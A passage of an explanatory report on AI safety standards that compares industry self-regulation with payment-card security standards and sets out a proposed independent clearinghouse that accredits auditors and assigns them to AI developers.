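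Civil society has little more say. The task force has promised to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, but being consulted does not let them decide what gets measured. Nguyen argues that the companies, left to themselves, would concentrate on whether AI can develop itself, its cyber, biological and chemical abilities, and whether people can control it. Child safety and leaks of personal data might get less attention. He would add a membership category for hospitals, banks, government laboratories and public interest groups. These members could advise on standards, object in public when the companies ignored them, and appeal to a government overseer, as the Council on Foreign Relations article describes.

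### The comparison with payment cards

PYMNTS's *AI Standards Push Can Borrow From the Payments Playbook* (2026) suggests payment security standards as a commercial model for AI standards. They turn the broad question of whether a business can be trusted with card details into testable technical requirements. In 2006 Visa, Mastercard and three other card companies set up a council to manage a common security standard. Among other things, the standard requires many businesses to have an approved company scan their internet-facing systems for weaknesses at least every three months. Banks enforce the standard through contracts, and shops barred from taking cards lose customers.

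AI developers could copy the precision of the card companies' rules. Enforcement is harder to copy, because the card companies wrote rules mainly for shops and processors, while AI developers would be writing rules for themselves. The nearest equivalent would be for cloud providers, insurers or large customers to refuse models that had not passed a test. PYMNTS reports that AI developers still disagree about who should evaluate models and how often.

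Chip cards are a better precedent for dividing the work. ISO/IEC 7816 covers the position of the metal contacts and how a card communicates with a reader. EMVCo, a company owned by six card networks, writes the payment specifications that build on it. But these are interoperability standards, which the networks wanted anyway so that cards would work in every shop.

### An independent clearinghouse

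Nguyen and his co-authors would separate three jobs that a self-regulatory body might combine: deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean, building the testing tools, and carrying out the evaluations. Industry could pay for the tools, perhaps through MLCommons. The definitions would need neutral funding, so that "no dollar generated by an AI company" influenced them. A government institute would meet that condition, but even SC 42 would not, because it depends on experts whose employers pay for their time.

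In the Federation of American Scientists proposal *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh object that developers either test their own models or choose the company that does. They claim that safety assurances rely "entirely" on these two methods. This overlooks government institutes, but an institute also needs the developer's permission to see a new model. The accord lets the company choose its auditor, so an auditor who reports an embarrassing failure may not be hired again.

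The clearinghouse would work in four steps:

1. The federal government sets up the clearinghouse and oversees the auditing firms.
2. The clearinghouse accredits auditors that meet minimum standards.
3. Developers that opt in pay fees, which give new auditing firms a source of income.
4. When a developer needs an audit, the clearinghouse chooses the auditor.

The last step does the most to protect independence, because an auditor no longer has to please the company it examines to get its next job. Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer this model to a purely governmental regulator partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. But a clearinghouse under federal oversight could face some of the same political pressure. Joining is also voluntary, which is a weakness because developers with more to hide have less reason to join.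 A state law or a large customer could give them a reason by accepting only audits that the clearinghouse had assigned.

Formal standards could play a larger role here than in the accord. Accreditation bodies in many countries already use ISO/IEC 17025 to judge whether testing laboratories are competent, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for organisations that audit AI management systems. The clearinghouse could adopt both instead of writing its own rules, which would make it easier for other countries to recognise its auditors. It would also have to state which test specifications it accepts, because two accredited firms could examine the same model with different benchmarks and reach opposite conclusions.
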